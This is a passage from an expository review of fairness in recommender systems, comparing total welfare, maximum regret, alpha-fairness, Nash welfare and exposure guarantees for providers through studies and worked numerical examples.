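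| At least a 60% chance of being worth it | 0.231 | 24.8% | 62.0% | 0.144 | 32.2% |
| Regret filter | 0.242 | 22.8% | 45.4% | 0.142 | 31.3% |
| Oracle | 0.377 | 17.6% | 40.9% | 0.159 | 27.8% |

The standard recommender raises mean utility a little, but it harms 39.7% of travellers and helps 43.8%. The regret filter closes about half of the gap in mean utility between the standard recommender and the oracle, and reduces the share of harmed travellers by about a fifth. The paper's text gives larger improvements, of two thirds and 30%, which do not match its tables. Inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient (0 means everyone gets the same), falls slightly under the regret filter. It is higher under the oracle, which has the highest mean utility.

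The best ceiling on regret was a loose one, the 95th percentile of regrets under the standard recommender. Stricter ceilings lowered mean utility because the recommender abstained more often, and the choices travellers then made for themselves were usually worse. Limiting regret can thus reduce welfare even when users have no conflict over which providers survive.

When the researchers changed their assumptions one at a time, the ranking of the policies by mean utility stayed the same in 34 of 35 variations. The ranking changed only when they doubled the recommender's uncertainty about travellers, which put the regret filter below the standard recommender.

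The study reports averages and shares, not the largest loss any one traveller suffers, so its results are not comparable with the maximum regrets above. The average losses are still substantial. Under the regret filter, harmed travellers lose 0.351 on average, which is more than the mean utility of a trip.

### How far to trust the numbers

Small choices in a simulation can reverse its conclusion. *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) reproduced an earlier simulation of whether recommenders make users behave more alike. The original compared pairs of users whose tastes the algorithm estimated to be similar, and found that every recommender made users more alike than an ideal one would. When Winecoff and colleagues changed one line of code, out of hundreds, to pair users by their true tastes instead, two common types of recommender made users less alike than the ideal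 one did.

The amount of regret depends just as much on how it is defined. The travel study's oracle recommends the best outing for each traveller according to their true preferences, so by the formal definition it should cause almost no regret. Yet 27.8% of travellers do worse with the recommender than they would without one. Uğurel and Yabe attribute this partly to congestion, which the oracle does not account for.

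Simple simulations can still be informative. Winecoff and colleagues give the example of Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods, which is unrealistic in almost every detail but isolates one mechanism that can produce segregation. Mladenov and colleagues' experiments also isolate a mechanism. They show that if providers leave for lack of an audience, ignoring this can both lower welfare and raise maximum regret, but they do not establish how large the effect would be on a real platform.

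*Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a review of recommenders that act as agents, recommends checking simulators against human judgements or live experiments. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for shopping in *UserArena*. They took two ranking policies that an online shop had compared in a live experiment and repeated the comparison in eight simulators based on language models. All eight correctly predicted the direction of the change in click-through rate, but five predicted less than 30% of its actual size and one predicted more than twice its actual size. The closest, the researchers' own, predicted 71%. Mladenov and colleagues' simulated users follow much simpler rules, so there is little reason to expect their figures to be more accurate.

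Maximum regret is probably harder to simulate accurately than average utility, because it depends on a single user. If a simulation leaves out a few people with very unusual tastes, its average utility could be almost exactly right while its maximum regret is far too low.

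## How can maximum regret be traded against total welfare?

A platform that maximises only total welfare has to accept whatever maximum regret results. To limit that regret, it has to include it in the calculation that produces its policy. Mladenov and colleagues show how to do this with one extra variable. Other researchers replace total welfare with a formula that gives more weight to users with less welfare.

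### The optimisation problem

The platform's problem can be written as a *mixed-integer linear program*. This means maximising a sum under linear constraints, where some variables can take any value in a range and others must be whole numbers. In a simplified version, each user sends one kind of query, and the program has two sets of variables:

- x(u, c) is the share of user u's queries that the platform sends to provider c, between 0 and 1.
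- y(c) is 1 if the platform keeps provider c and 0 if it lets the provider go.

Write r(u, c) for the utility of a match, n(u) for the number of queries that u sends per epoch and T(c) for the provider's viability threshold. The platform maximises

W = sum of n(u) · x(u, c) · r(u, c) over all users and providers

under three constraints:

- Each user's shares add up to 1, so every query gets an answer.
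- x(u, c) ≤ y(c), so nobody is sent to a provider that has left.
- The sum of n(u) · x(u, c) over all users is at least T(c) · y(c), so every provider that stays reaches its threshold. If y(c) is 0, this constraint has no effect.

The full version has a separate share for each kind of query and each time step, which allows later recommendations to count for less.

Once the platform has decided which providers to keep, standard software can quickly find the best shares. In the earlier example with six users and three providers, there are seven sets of providers to try. Keeping all three yields a total of 10 − 2ε, compared with 8 + 2ε for providers 1 and 2, 8 for 1 and 3, 6 for 2 and 3, and at most 5 + ε for any single provider. The platform therefore keeps all three when ε is small.

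### A penalty or a cap

The best utility a user could get, B(u), is a constant in this model, so each user's regret is also a linear expression in the shares. Mladenov and colleagues add a variable MR, with one constraint per user:

MR ≥ B(u) − U(u).

The platform then maximises W − λ · MR, where the designer chooses λ. Since a higher MR lowers the score, the solution sets MR to the lowest value the constraints allow, which is the largest regret of any user. Setting λ = 0 gives the utilitarian rule, while a very large λ gives the minimax-regret rule, with total welfare used only to break ties.

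In the example with users A, B and C, the four policies score as follows:

| Policy | Total welfare | Maximum regret | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 18 | 4 | 18 − 4λ |
| Q | 15 | 4 | 15 − 4λ |
| R | 16 | 2 | 16 − 2λ |
| S | 3 | 9 | 3 − 9λ |

P and R tie at λ = 1, and R has the highest score for any larger λ. Q never has the highest score, because P has the same maximum regret and a higher total. If the platform can randomise, choosing P or Q with equal probability yields a total of 16.5 and a maximum regret of 2, and this scores higher than P when λ exceeds 0.75.

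λ is an exchange rate: the number of units of total welfare the platform will give up to reduce the largest regret by one unit. Its effect depends on the number of users. On a platform with a million users, λ = 1 means taking at most a millionth of a unit from each user, on average, to spare the worst case one unit. With λ = 1,000, it is a thousandth of a unit each. A designer who copies λ from a small test to a large platform therefore makes the penalty much weaker.

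The penalty can also hurt people who are badly off. In the earlier example with twelve users, moving user 3 adds seven times as much to maximum regret as to total welfare. If the platform has to move user 3 entirely or not at all, any λ above 1/7 prevents the move, and nine users get nothing.

Instead of using a penalty, the designer can set a cap and maximise W subject to MR ≤ k. In the three-user example, a cap of 4 or more gives P, and a cap of at least 2 but below 4 gives R. No policy satisfies a cap below 2, so it helps to find the lowest achievable maximum regret before choosing k. The designer chooses the largest tolerable loss when setting a cap, then finds out how much the cap reduces welfare. Setting a penalty instead requires deciding how much welfare a reduction in maximum regret is worth, and the remaining loss is known only afterwards.

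A cap can also lead to policies that no penalty would select. Suppose the three users had a fifth option with a total of 16.8 and a maximum regret of 3. Under a cap of 3, the platform would choose it. But its score under a penalty, 16.8 − 3λ, is below P's whenever λ is less than 1.2 and below R's whenever λ is more than 0.8, so it never has the highest score. If the platform could randomise evenly between P and R, it would get a total of 17 with the same maximum regret of 3, so it would no longer choose the fifth option. But a platform cannot always mix policies this way, because a provider either stays or leaves.

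Mladenov and colleagues suggest the penalty for cases where users' returns do not diminish, since high individual utility is then less likely to emerge without it. But without experiments that vary λ, it is unclear how much a given penalty would reduce regret or welfare.

### Why platforms have to approximate

With 50 providers there are more than a quadrillion possible sets to keep, and every known method needs something close to an exhaustive search in the worst case. Mladenov and colleagues argue that the problem is NP-hard by comparing it with facility location, the problem of deciding where to open warehouses to serve customers. They treat facility location as the special case where every threshold is zero. That argument is too loose, because with no thresholds and no opening cost, the platform can keep every provider.

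The difficulty comes from choosing which providers' viewer thresholds to meet. Suppose every provider needs three viewers and exactly three users like it. Then everyone can get a match they like only if there is a set of providers whose fans include every user exactly once. Deciding whether such a set exists is a version of the exact cover problem, which is NP-hard.

A *greedy* method avoids the search by repeatedly adding the provider that raises total welfare most. This works reasonably well because providers have diminishing returns, so a jazz channel adds less if the platform already has one. Mladenov and colleagues prove that total welfare has this property, called submodularity, and that it allows a fast algorithm to guarantee at least 1/e of the maximum, or about 37%. Huttenlocher and colleagues extend the result to several recommendations per user, with a factor just below 1/e. In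 their version, the total number of recommendations is limited, and each provider uses up as many of them as its threshold.

Both guarantees are for welfare alone, so a policy could reach 37% of the maximum welfare, or even 100%, while one user gets nothing. The proof also no longer applies once the objective includes the regret penalty, because reductions in maximum regret do not have diminishing returns. Suppose two users each like only one provider, a different niche provider for each, worth 5 units to them, and nobody else has a regret above 1. Adding one of these providers leaves the maximum regret at 5, because the other user still loses 5. Adding the second brings it down to 1 or less, so the second provider reduces maximum regret more than the first.

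In their experiments, Mladenov and colleagues instead let y(c) take fractional values and round them. In preliminary tests, this achieved about the same welfare as the greedy method and ran faster, but they prove no guarantee for it. Rounding can increase a user's regret. If a user gets 10 units from a favourite provider and nothing from any other, keeping "half" of that provider means a regret of 5, but rounding the fraction down to zero raises the regret to 10. A platform that uses this method with a penalty or a cap should therefore recalculate the maximum regret after rounding.

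### What the largest regret leaves out

MR depends only on the user with the largest regret. If three users have regrets of 4, 4 and 0 under one policy and 4, 2 and 2 under another, both policies have the same total welfare and the same maximum regret. No value of λ therefore favours one over the other, although the second spares one user a large loss by splitting it between two users.

A more serious problem arises when the platform can't help the user with the largest regret without large losses to other users. Suppose a user's favourite channel needs 10,000 viewers and only three people like it. Unless the platform makes thousands of others worse off, this user loses, say, 9 units. The maximum regret is then 9 under every realistic policy, even if everyone else also loses up to 9 units, so the penalty doesn't affect the choice between these policies. *Equity by Design?* (2026) similarly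 objects that maximising the lowest normalised utility is sensitive to outliers and computationally demanding.

One remedy is to average the regret of the worst-affected few per cent of users, a measure called conditional value at risk. Another is Yu's family of rules, which adds up regrets raised to a power p. In the three-user example, P has one regret of 4 and R has three regrets of 2. R therefore scores better when 3 × 2^p is less than 4^p, or when p exceeds about 1.58. At p = 2, every user's regret still counts, but one regret of 4 counts as much as four regrets of 2.

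### From the total to the worst-off

Most work on compromises between the total and the worst-off uses utilities instead of regrets. Network engineers developed one widely used formula, *α-fairness*, for sharing bandwidth. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to groups of learning agents. It converts each user's utility x into

x^(1−α) / (1 − α), or ln x if α = 1,

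and adds up the results. With α = 0, the sum is total welfare. As α grows, an extra unit counts for more if it goes to someone who has little, and in the limit only the worst-off user matters, as under the maximin rule.

At α = 1, maximising the sum of logarithms is the same as maximising the product of all utilities, called the *Nash product* or Nash social welfare. The four policies have products of 0, 120, 96 and 1, so Q ranks first. P ranks last because C gets nothing under it.

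| α | P | Q | R | S | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (total welfare) | 18 | 15 | 16 | 3 | P |
| 0.4 | 12.4 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 5 | R |
| 1 (logarithm of the Nash product) | −∞ | 4.79 | 4.56 | 0 | Q |
| 2 | −∞ | −0.62 | −0.79 | −3 | Q |
| Limit (lowest utility) | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Q |

P is best up to an α of about 0.27, R from there to about 0.51, and Q for any higher value. Going from R to Q doubles the maximum regret, from 2 to 4, because C's gain comes from A, who had more to lose. A higher α therefore does not always reduce maximum regret. α-fairness gives priority to users with low utility, even if they already have nearly everything the system could give them.

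The Nash product is also sensitive to outliers. If a user gets no utility under any policy, the product is zero for every policy. Xu and colleagues add a small constant to every utility to keep the formula defined.

Economists often choose between such formulas by asking which general principles they satisfy. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025), which argues for the Nash product, lists two. The first is that an allocation should rank above any allocation it Pareto-dominates. The second is that the ranking of two allocations should depend only on what users get under those two. Regret violates the second principle. If P were not available, the most A could get would fall from 10 to 8, and the most B could get would fall from 8 to 6. Q's maximum regret would then fall from 4 to 2, the same as R's, although Q and R would give every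 user exactly what they gave before. This is a defect if what a user could have had doesn't matter to fairness, but someone who uses regret presumably thinks it does.

*FairFRESH* (2026) compares the three main options in a system that recommends food to households. In tests on 100 households of four, the egalitarian rule was the most equal and the utilitarian rule the least equal, with the Nash product in between. The Nash product also had the highest recall of any coordinated strategy, meaning its top 20 recommendations included more of the foods members were known to like. In a separate test, letting members take turns had about the same recall as the Nash product (0.216 against 0.218) and was slightly more equal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.097 against 0.106. A complicated formula may therefore add little for small groups. Taking turns also requires only each person's ranking, not a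 common scale of utility.

### Generalised Lorenz curves

A designer may prefer to see who gains and who loses before choosing a formula. *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2021) uses the *generalised Lorenz curve* for this. With users sorted from worst-off to best-off, the curve shows the welfare of the worst-off user, the combined welfare of the two worst-off, and so on up to the total.

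| Policy | Worst-off user | Two worst-off users | All three users |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 8 | 18 |
| Q | 4 | 9 | 15 |
| R | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| S | 1 | 2 | 3 |

One policy *Lorenz-dominates* another if its curve is at least as high everywhere and higher somewhere. Q and R both dominate S. The curves of P, Q and R cross, so none of the three dominates another. Do and colleagues define a ranking as fair if no alternative Lorenz-dominates it, taking users and providers together.

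This is a weak requirement. In the example, P satisfies it while leaving C with nothing, because no other policy has as high a total. The definition rules out waste and inequality that does not raise the total, but it does not specify how much of the total welfare the worst-off are entitled to. If the platform can randomise, the definition also rules out R, since the even mixture of P and Q has a curve of 2, 8.5 and 16.5.

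To choose among the remaining policies, Do and colleagues maximise a *concave* welfare function, one in which each additional unit counts for less the more a user already has. Their formula is

(1 − w) × (sum of f(utility) over users) + w × (sum of g(exposure) over providers),

where w is the weight on providers, and f and g belong to the same family of curves as α-fairness. They prove that if both curves are strictly concave and both sides have some weight, every maximum is fair by their definition. Methods that subtract a penalty for inequality have no such guarantee and can leave everyone worse off. As f becomes more sharply curved, the solution approaches *leximin*, which does as much as possible for the worst-off user, then for the next worst-off, and so on. Leximin thus still protects other users when nobody can help the worst-off one.

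The method is also easier to compute than the program with thresholds. At each step, the algorithm scores an item for a user by multiplying the item's value to the user by how much an extra unit of utility would count for that user, then adding a bonus for exposing the provider. With the Nash product, the multiplier is one divided by the user's current utility, so it is four times as large for someone with 2 units as for someone with 8. Badly served users therefore get more of what they like, while well-served users see more of the providers that need exposure. The algorithm sorts the items by score, blends the new rankings with the old ones and repeats. *Fast online ranking with fairness of exposure* adapts this to users who arrive one at a time, with about as much computation as ordinary sorting. The speed depends on assuming that the value of exposure to a provider changes gradually. If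 providers leave below a threshold, the platform again has to choose which ones to keep, which is the hard part of the computation.

Helping the worst-off users can greatly reduce total welfare. Do and colleagues tested their method on about 13,000 Twitter users by recommending people who would follow each other back. Maximising a sharply curved welfare function, equivalent to α = 6, instead of total utility raised the combined utility of the worst-off tenth from 120 to 280 but reduced total utility from about 17,000 to 6,400. Total utility therefore fell by about 66 units for each unit that the worst-off tenth gained. This setting is extreme, and milder ones reduce the total by less. The figures also describe estimated utilities, because the researchers treated their estimates of people's preferences as correct.

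### When users are recommended to one another

On dating and job platforms, the recommended items are also people. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (Tomita and Yokoyama, 2026) models such a platform, where a match requires both people to express interest and a person's utility is their expected number of matches. The paper defines a policy as unfair if someone *envies* another person on the same side of the platform, meaning that the first person would get more matches if the platform recommended them the way it recommends the second.

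Their smallest example has two people, whom one could call Ann and Bea, who both want to meet Carl. Carl would accept Ann for certain and Bea with a probability of 1 − ε. He always looks at the first profile on his list but looks at the second only half the time. With ε = 0.1, the highest total comes from always listing Ann first:

| | Ann always first | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's expected matches | 1 | 0.75 |
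| Bea's expected matches | 0.45 | 0.675 |
| Total | 1.45 | 1.425 |
| Maximum regret | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Bea envies Ann, because in Ann's place she would have 0.9 expected matches. Because Carl slightly prefers Ann, Bea gets only half of the matches she could have had. Random order removes the envy and lowers the total by less than 2%. It also maximises the product of Ann's and Bea's utilities, whatever the value of ε. With a penalty on maximum regret, random order is better than always listing Ann first whenever λ is above 0.125.

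Tomita and Yokoyama prove that this holds more generally. If each person looks only at the first profile, a policy that maximises the Nash product on each side, while holding the other side's recommendations fixed, creates no envy. If people look further down the list, any remaining envy is small, provided that everyone has enough others on their side with nearly the same prospects.

The researchers then simulated a platform with 75 people on one side and 50 on the other. They varied how much people agree about who is attractive, from 0 (purely individual tastes) to 1 (everyone has the same ranking). The table shows averages over ten runs. The number of envious pairs is the total for both sides, out of a possible 8,000.

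| Agreement about who is attractive | Matches: total / Nash | Envious pairs: total / Nash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 136.4 / 136.0 | 21 / 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 107.9 / 105.6 | 84 / 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 97.6 / 92.1 | 738 / 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 90.5 / 79.6 | 2,465 / 2.1 |

When tastes differ, removing envy reduces matches by almost nothing, because people are not competing for the same partners. When agreement in tastes is 0.8, removing envy reduces matches by 12%. On data from 200 men and 200 women on a Japanese dating platform, the Nash method cut envious pairs from 765 to 45 and matches by 19%, from 111.4 to 90.4.

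A compromise may remove most of the envy while losing fewer matches than the Nash product does. Tomita and Yokoyama also tried intermediate values of α, using a faster, approximate algorithm. On data from a speed-dating experiment with about 550 participants, the version that aimed for the highest total produced 160.0 matches and 8,460 envious pairs. At α = 0.8, matches fell by 7% to 148.6 and envious pairs fell to 376. The Nash product removed another 341 envious pairs but reduced matches to 132.0.

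These figures partly reflect how good the algorithms are. On the same data, a simple heuristic that repeatedly pairs people off produced 180.5 matches and 1,754 envious pairs, better on both counts than the method meant to maximise matches. A platform using that method could have gained matches and reduced envy by switching to the heuristic. Envy is also only a partial guide to regret here, because the study counts how many people envy someone and not how much they lose.

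## Which users pay when providers are guaranteed exposure?

Mladenov and colleagues support a provider only when users gain from keeping it. Many platforms and researchers instead guarantee every provider, such as a seller, musician or author, a minimum number of views, whether or not users would miss them. Without such a rule, recommendations can leave out much of the catalogue. In a prototype that Greenwood and colleagues built for arXiv, a repository of research papers, more than 47% of papers had less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching any given user, even with as many users as papers.

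To guarantee a provider views, the platform has to use some users' recommendations. Suppose 100 users each get 10 units from film A and 6 from film B, and the platform guarantees B 20 views out of every 100. Total welfare falls from 1,000 to 920. The platform can always show B to the same 20 users, who lose 4 units each, or it can rotate B among all 100 users, who lose 0.8 each on average. Total welfare is the same either way, but maximum regret is five times as high if the same 20 users always get B.

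The *price of fairness* is the share of some desired quantity that a platform gives up by adding a fairness requirement. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis introduced it in 2011 to measure lost efficiency across a whole system, which corresponds here to lost total welfare. By that measure, the price of B's guarantee is 8%. Greenwood and colleagues instead measure the fall in the worst-off user's normalised utility. That price is 8% if all users take turns getting B and 40% if the same 20 users always get it.

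### Diverse tastes make a guarantee cheaper

In the model of Greenwood and colleagues, each user receives one recommendation, drawn at random from probabilities that the platform sets. A match is worth the same to the user and to the item. The model normalises items' utilities as well as users', dividing each item's utility by what it would get if the platform showed it to everyone. The platform then maximises the lowest normalised utility of any user, subject to

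lowest normalised utility of any item ≥ γ × the highest such minimum that any policy can achieve.

The exposure guaranteed to providers rises from zero at γ = 0 to the highest possible level at γ = 1. Without a guarantee, every user gets their favourite item, so the lowest normalised utility is 1. A full guarantee therefore reduces the lowest normalised utility by the largest regret of any user, measured as a share of that user's best utility.

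Their example has two items. Half the users get 0.9 from the first item and 0.1 from the second, and the other half get the reverse. If the platform shows everyone their favourite, each item gets 90% of what it would get from being shown to everyone, and no policy can raise both items above that. The full guarantee therefore leaves no user worse off.

Now suppose that all users get 0.9 from the first item and 0.1 from the second. An item's normalised utility is then its share of the recommendations, so a full guarantee gives each item half. Every user averages 0.5 units, which is 56% of their best, a loss of 44%. At γ = 0.5, the second item gets a quarter of the recommendations and the loss is 22%. The loss grows linearly with the guarantee, and no choice of recipients can avoid it because nobody prefers the second item.

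Greenwood and colleagues prove a more general version for two types of user who rank any number of items in opposite orders. The loss to users from a full guarantee is smallest when the two types are equally common, and it rises steadily as one type comes to dominate. They call this effect "free fairness", but the theorem only establishes where the loss is smallest, and even there it can be well above zero. Suppose three items are worth 10, 5 and 1 to one type and 1, 5 and 10 to the other. The middle item is nobody's favourite, but the guarantee means some users must receive it. The loss is 24% with an even mix of users and would be 47% if everyone had the same tastes.

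A platform should therefore apply an exposure guarantee to its whole audience at once. Requiring a minimum share for each item within every genre community separately would impose the guarantee on groups with similar tastes, where users lose the most from it.

### Users whose tastes are unknown

A platform has no history for a new user, so it may assume that the user's tastes are the average of everyone else's. This makes new users seem easy to please, so an algorithm that has to give unpopular items exposure will tend to show those items to new users.

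Suppose a platform has a comedy, a documentary and a horror film, and three equally large groups of users. Comedy fans get 10 units of utility from the comedy, 1 from the documentary and almost none from the horror film. For horror fans, the values for the comedy and the horror film are swapped. The third group is new users, half of them comedy fans and half horror fans, but the platform does not know which are which. It estimates that each new user would get 5 units from the comedy, 1 from the documentary and 5 from the horror film.

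To meet the documentary's guarantee, the platform has to show it to someone. Showing it to a known comedy fan lowers that person's utility by 9 units, while showing it to a new user appears to lower theirs by only 4. With a full guarantee, the platform therefore shows the documentary to new users every time and to known users a quarter of the time. The table gives average utility as a share of the best each user could get.

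| | Known users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 100% | 50% |
| Full guarantee, if the platform knew all tastes | 55% | 55% |
| Full guarantee, with new users' tastes unknown | 77.5% | 10% |

The films fare equally well under both versions of the guarantee. When the platform does not know new users' preferences, the loss only moves from known users to new ones, and known users do better than they would if the platform knew everyone's preferences. Maximising the lowest normalised utility does not prevent this, because a full guarantee leaves only one possible allocation under the platform's estimates.

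If the documentary were worth less than 1 unit, new users would get less than 10% of their best. Greenwood and colleagues prove that this share can be arbitrarily close to zero. In their setting, without a guarantee, not knowing new users' tastes need not reduce the worst-off user's utility by more than half, but with a full guarantee it can remove nearly all of it. The theorem concerns the worst case, in which the platform has no information about new users and sets the highest possible guarantee.

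### A test with research papers

To see how much of this happens in practice, Greenwood and colleagues used 14,307 computer science papers posted to arXiv in 2020 and 20,512 authors who had posted papers both that year and earlier. They treated the authors as users and estimated how much each would value a new paper by comparing its text with the author's earlier papers. They then drew random samples of 200 papers and 500 authors and computed the best policy for 50 values of γ.

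The guarantee reduced the worst-off user's utility only slightly on average up to about γ = 0.9, but the loss rose steeply beyond that point. When the researchers repeated the test with authors from a single cluster of similar interests, the loss was larger, as the theorem predicts. A platform could therefore guarantee every paper about nine-tenths of the highest possible exposure with only a small loss to the worst-off user on average.

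To simulate new users, the researchers picked a random 10% of authors and pretended to know nothing about them. These authors received poor recommendations even without a guarantee, and adding one made little difference on average. The guarantee did reduce what they would have received if the platform had known their tastes, so the gap due to ignorance narrowed slightly. In smaller samples with different measures of fairness, the gap sometimes widened when the guarantee was close to its maximum. The theorem's worst case therefore seems uncommon, at least on this data, and the more immediate problem for new users is that the platform doesn't know what they like.

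The utilities in this test are only similarities between texts. They predict which papers an author later cites, but weakly, with an adjusted R² of 0.09, where 1 is a perfect fit. The study also recommends just one paper per user.

### What changes with longer lists

*Equity by Design?* repeats the comparison with lists of one, five and ten items, using film ratings from MovieLens, product reviews from Amazon and an artificial dataset. It guarantees each item a minimum number of views. With one recommendation per user, average utility barely changed as the guarantee rose. With ten recommendations, a full guarantee reduced it by 15–25%, depending on the dataset.

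The researchers suggest that a single slot is easy to fill because, with diverse tastes, almost every item is close to somebody's favourite. In a list of ten, the platform has to place guaranteed items in many slots for every user, and users' losses add up. The researchers offer this as an intuition and leave a proof to future work.

Part of the contrast may come from how the guarantee works when each user gets one recommendation. The full film dataset has 943 users and 1,680 films, so at least 737 films then get no views under any policy. The highest minimum the platform can guarantee is therefore zero views, which takes nothing from users. With ten recommendations per user there are 9,430 views, enough to guarantee each film five. The finding that users lose almost nothing is more informative on the artificial data, where there are 1,000 users and 1,000 items and a full guarantee means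 exactly one view for each item.

The study also assumes that users give equal attention to every position in a list. In the simulations by Mladenov and colleagues, a platform could put subsidised items in later positions, where users lost little. On a platform where people mostly watch the first recommendation, users might therefore lose less than 15–25% under a guarantee, unless it counted later positions as less exposure for providers.

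A moderate guarantee can help buyers when stock is limited. In shopping simulations, guarantees of about 30–60% of the maximum often increased the share of stock sold, because the recommender sent fewer shoppers to sold-out products. This benefit does not apply to films and songs, which do not run out.

### Protecting groups of users

An average loss of 20% could mean that everyone loses 20% or that some groups lose much more. *Equity by Design?* therefore measures losses by group, using clusters of users with similar interests. A group's loss L(g) is the average regret of its members, where each member's regret is a share of the value of the best list that person could have had.

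The study then minimises the conditional value at risk of these losses, which is their average over the worst-affected groups. If G is the number of groups and s is the fraction of groups to protect, it equals the lowest value, over all choices of a cut-off τ, of

τ + (1 / (s · G)) × sum of max(L(g) − τ, 0) over all groups g.

Suppose that, of ten groups, one loses 40%, one loses 30% and eight lose 10% each. With s = 0.2, the measure should equal the average loss of the two worst-off groups, which is 35%. A cut-off of 30% gives this value, since 30% + (40% − 30%) / 2 = 35%. With s = 1 the measure is the average loss over all groups, 15%, and with s = 0.1 it is the largest loss, 40%.

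When the platform maximised average utility or the utility of the worst-off individual, disadvantaged groups received recommendations that were 20–40% less relevant than those of advantaged groups. Minimising conditional value at risk narrowed these gaps, and the researchers report no meaningful loss to other groups. Maximising the worst-off individual's utility may have done so little for disadvantaged groups because this measure, like maximum regret, can depend entirely on one person whom no policy serves well.

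In the runs for which the study reports the setting, the platform protects the worst 5% of groups. The datasets have between 9 and 18 groups, so 5% is less than one group, and the formula reduces to the largest group loss. The platform is in effect following the minimax-regret rule, applied to groups and with regret measured as a share of each user's best. One unusual user hardly changes a large group's average, so this rule avoids the problem of a single outlier but also doesn't protect that user. The result also depends on how the researchers drew the groups, and they tried only one grouping per dataset.

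### Flexible users

Users who enjoy almost anything lose little from an unfamiliar recommendation. A platform that wants to meet an exposure guarantee while keeping total welfare high will therefore recommend the guaranteed items to these users. Some algorithms do this explicitly. *Who Pays?* (Farastu, Mattei and Burke, 2022) describes one that identifies users with varied histories and gives provider fairness more weight when it ranks items for them.

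This creates an incentive to appear inflexible. Suppose four flexible users each lose 3 units under a guarantee, for a total of 12. One of them starts clicking only on crime dramas. The platform concludes that this user won't accept anything else and shifts the burden to the other three, who now lose 4 units each. The crime-drama viewer loses 1 unit from the narrower recommendations, instead of 3 from the guarantee. Total losses rise from 12 to 13, and maximum regret rises from 3 to 4.

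Farastu and colleagues call this behaviour *ε-bossiness*. In the theory of voting and allocation, bossiness means changing what others receive without changing one's own result. The ε stands for the small sacrifice the user makes. If the platform did not pass the burden on to other users, the providers would lose exposure instead.

They discuss several defences:

- The platform could stop adjusting for flexibility. But a model of someone's tastes already contains information about how they react to unfamiliar providers, so this is hard to do completely.
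- It could put a minimum number of guaranteed items in everyone's list. Users might then learn to skip them.
- It could cap the loss of any one user. People could still avoid their own share, but they could not push unlimited losses onto others.

A cap of this kind works like the cap on maximum regret in the optimisation problem, and it is difficult to apply for the same reason. The platform has to calculate everyone's recommendations together, but real users arrive one at a time.

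*Who Pays?* is a position paper without experiments and does not establish how many users would try to manipulate the system. Few users know how a recommender assigns guaranteed items, and the benefit to any one of them may be small. Manipulation may also matter less than the platform's own errors in estimating tastes. An algorithm can easily confuse a new user whose estimated tastes are average with someone who enjoys everything. The person with broad tastes loses little from a guaranteed item, but the new user may lose a lot.

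### How many users lose, and by how much

A measure based on the worst-off user's loss is the same whether one user or half of all users suffer that loss. According to Greenwood and colleagues, Jon Kleinberg and Michela Meister addressed this in 2024 by assuming a maximal guarantee and asking what proportion of users can suffer a given loss in the worst case.

If users lose 20% of their best utility on average, and nobody's loss is negative, then at most 40% of them can lose half or more, and at most 20% can lose everything. A small average loss therefore rules out large losses for most users but allows them for a substantial minority.

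Data from a Chinese video app show uneven losses of this kind. In *Regret-aware Re-ranking for Guaranteeing Two-sided Fairness and Accuracy in Recommender Systems*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025) re-examined BankFair, a method they had published the year before. The same guarantee is harder on users when few people visit. If a provider is guaranteed 100 views a day, that takes up 10% of the recommendations on a day with 1,000, but half on a day with 200. BankFair adapts a rule for dividing a bankrupt person's estate to shift some of the guaranteed exposure from quiet days to busy ones. This protects average accuracy, which measures how close users' lists come to the best lists the system could give them. But even on the day with the highest average accuracy, the average was above the platform's minimum while about 41% of the 933 users were below it.

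Their new method, BankFair+, penalises large individual losses. If q is the accuracy of a user's list and q* is the accuracy of the best list for that user, it sets the user's satisfaction at

q + 1 − e^(δ(q* − q)),

where a higher δ makes large shortfalls count for more. With δ = 3, one user with a shortfall of 0.4 adds a penalty of 2.32. Two users with shortfalls of 0.2 add 0.82 each, or 1.64 together. The platform therefore prefers to split the loss, although the total shortfall is the same. As δ increases, the largest shortfalls dominate, as they do when p increases in Yu's family of rules.

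The formula comes from *regret theory*, an account of decisions under uncertainty in which people feel worse about an outcome when they compare it with a better one they could have had. Users of a recommender seldom see the better list, but the formula spreads losses among them whether or not they feel regret.

Ye and colleagues compared the methods on lists of ten videos, using settings that gave at least 75% of providers their minimum exposure. Under BankFair+, the lowest accuracy for any user was 74% of the highest. The figure was 49% under BankFair and 6.5% under CPFair, another method that aims to be fair to both users and providers. BankFair+ also had the highest average accuracy of the methods compared, which suggests that it didn't raise this ratio just by giving the best-served users worse lists.

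Raising δ in BankFair+ improved users' average accuracy and the ratio between worst and best, but fewer providers reached their minimum exposure and exposure became less equal. BankFair+ also doesn't guarantee any user a level of accuracy, because it replaces individual minimums with a softer target to avoid demands that no policy could satisfy. Accuracy was measured with the system's own estimates of what people like, so if the system misjudged a user, that user's loss would not appear in the results.

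### Do providers have claims of their own?

Mladenov and colleagues leave the providers' own interests out of the objective, so only a net gain to users can justify a subsidy. A uniform guarantee can fail this test in two ways. It may support a provider whose closure would harm no user, in which case the users diverted to it lose and no other user gains. It may also be too small to keep a provider open. If a channel needs 1,000 viewers to survive, attracts 600 by itself and is guaranteed 800, the platform diverts 200 people to it and the channel still closes.

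These are good objections if providers matter only as a means to users' welfare. But a musician or a political commentator also has an interest in being heard. *Democracy Needs Reach* (2026) defends minimum levels of recommendation for political speech partly for the sake of equality between speakers. It adds that a guarantee also benefits listeners by giving them a wider range of competing ideas. Mladenov and colleagues could include the benefit to listeners by using a broader measure of user utility, but to include equality between speakers they would have to change whose welfare counts.

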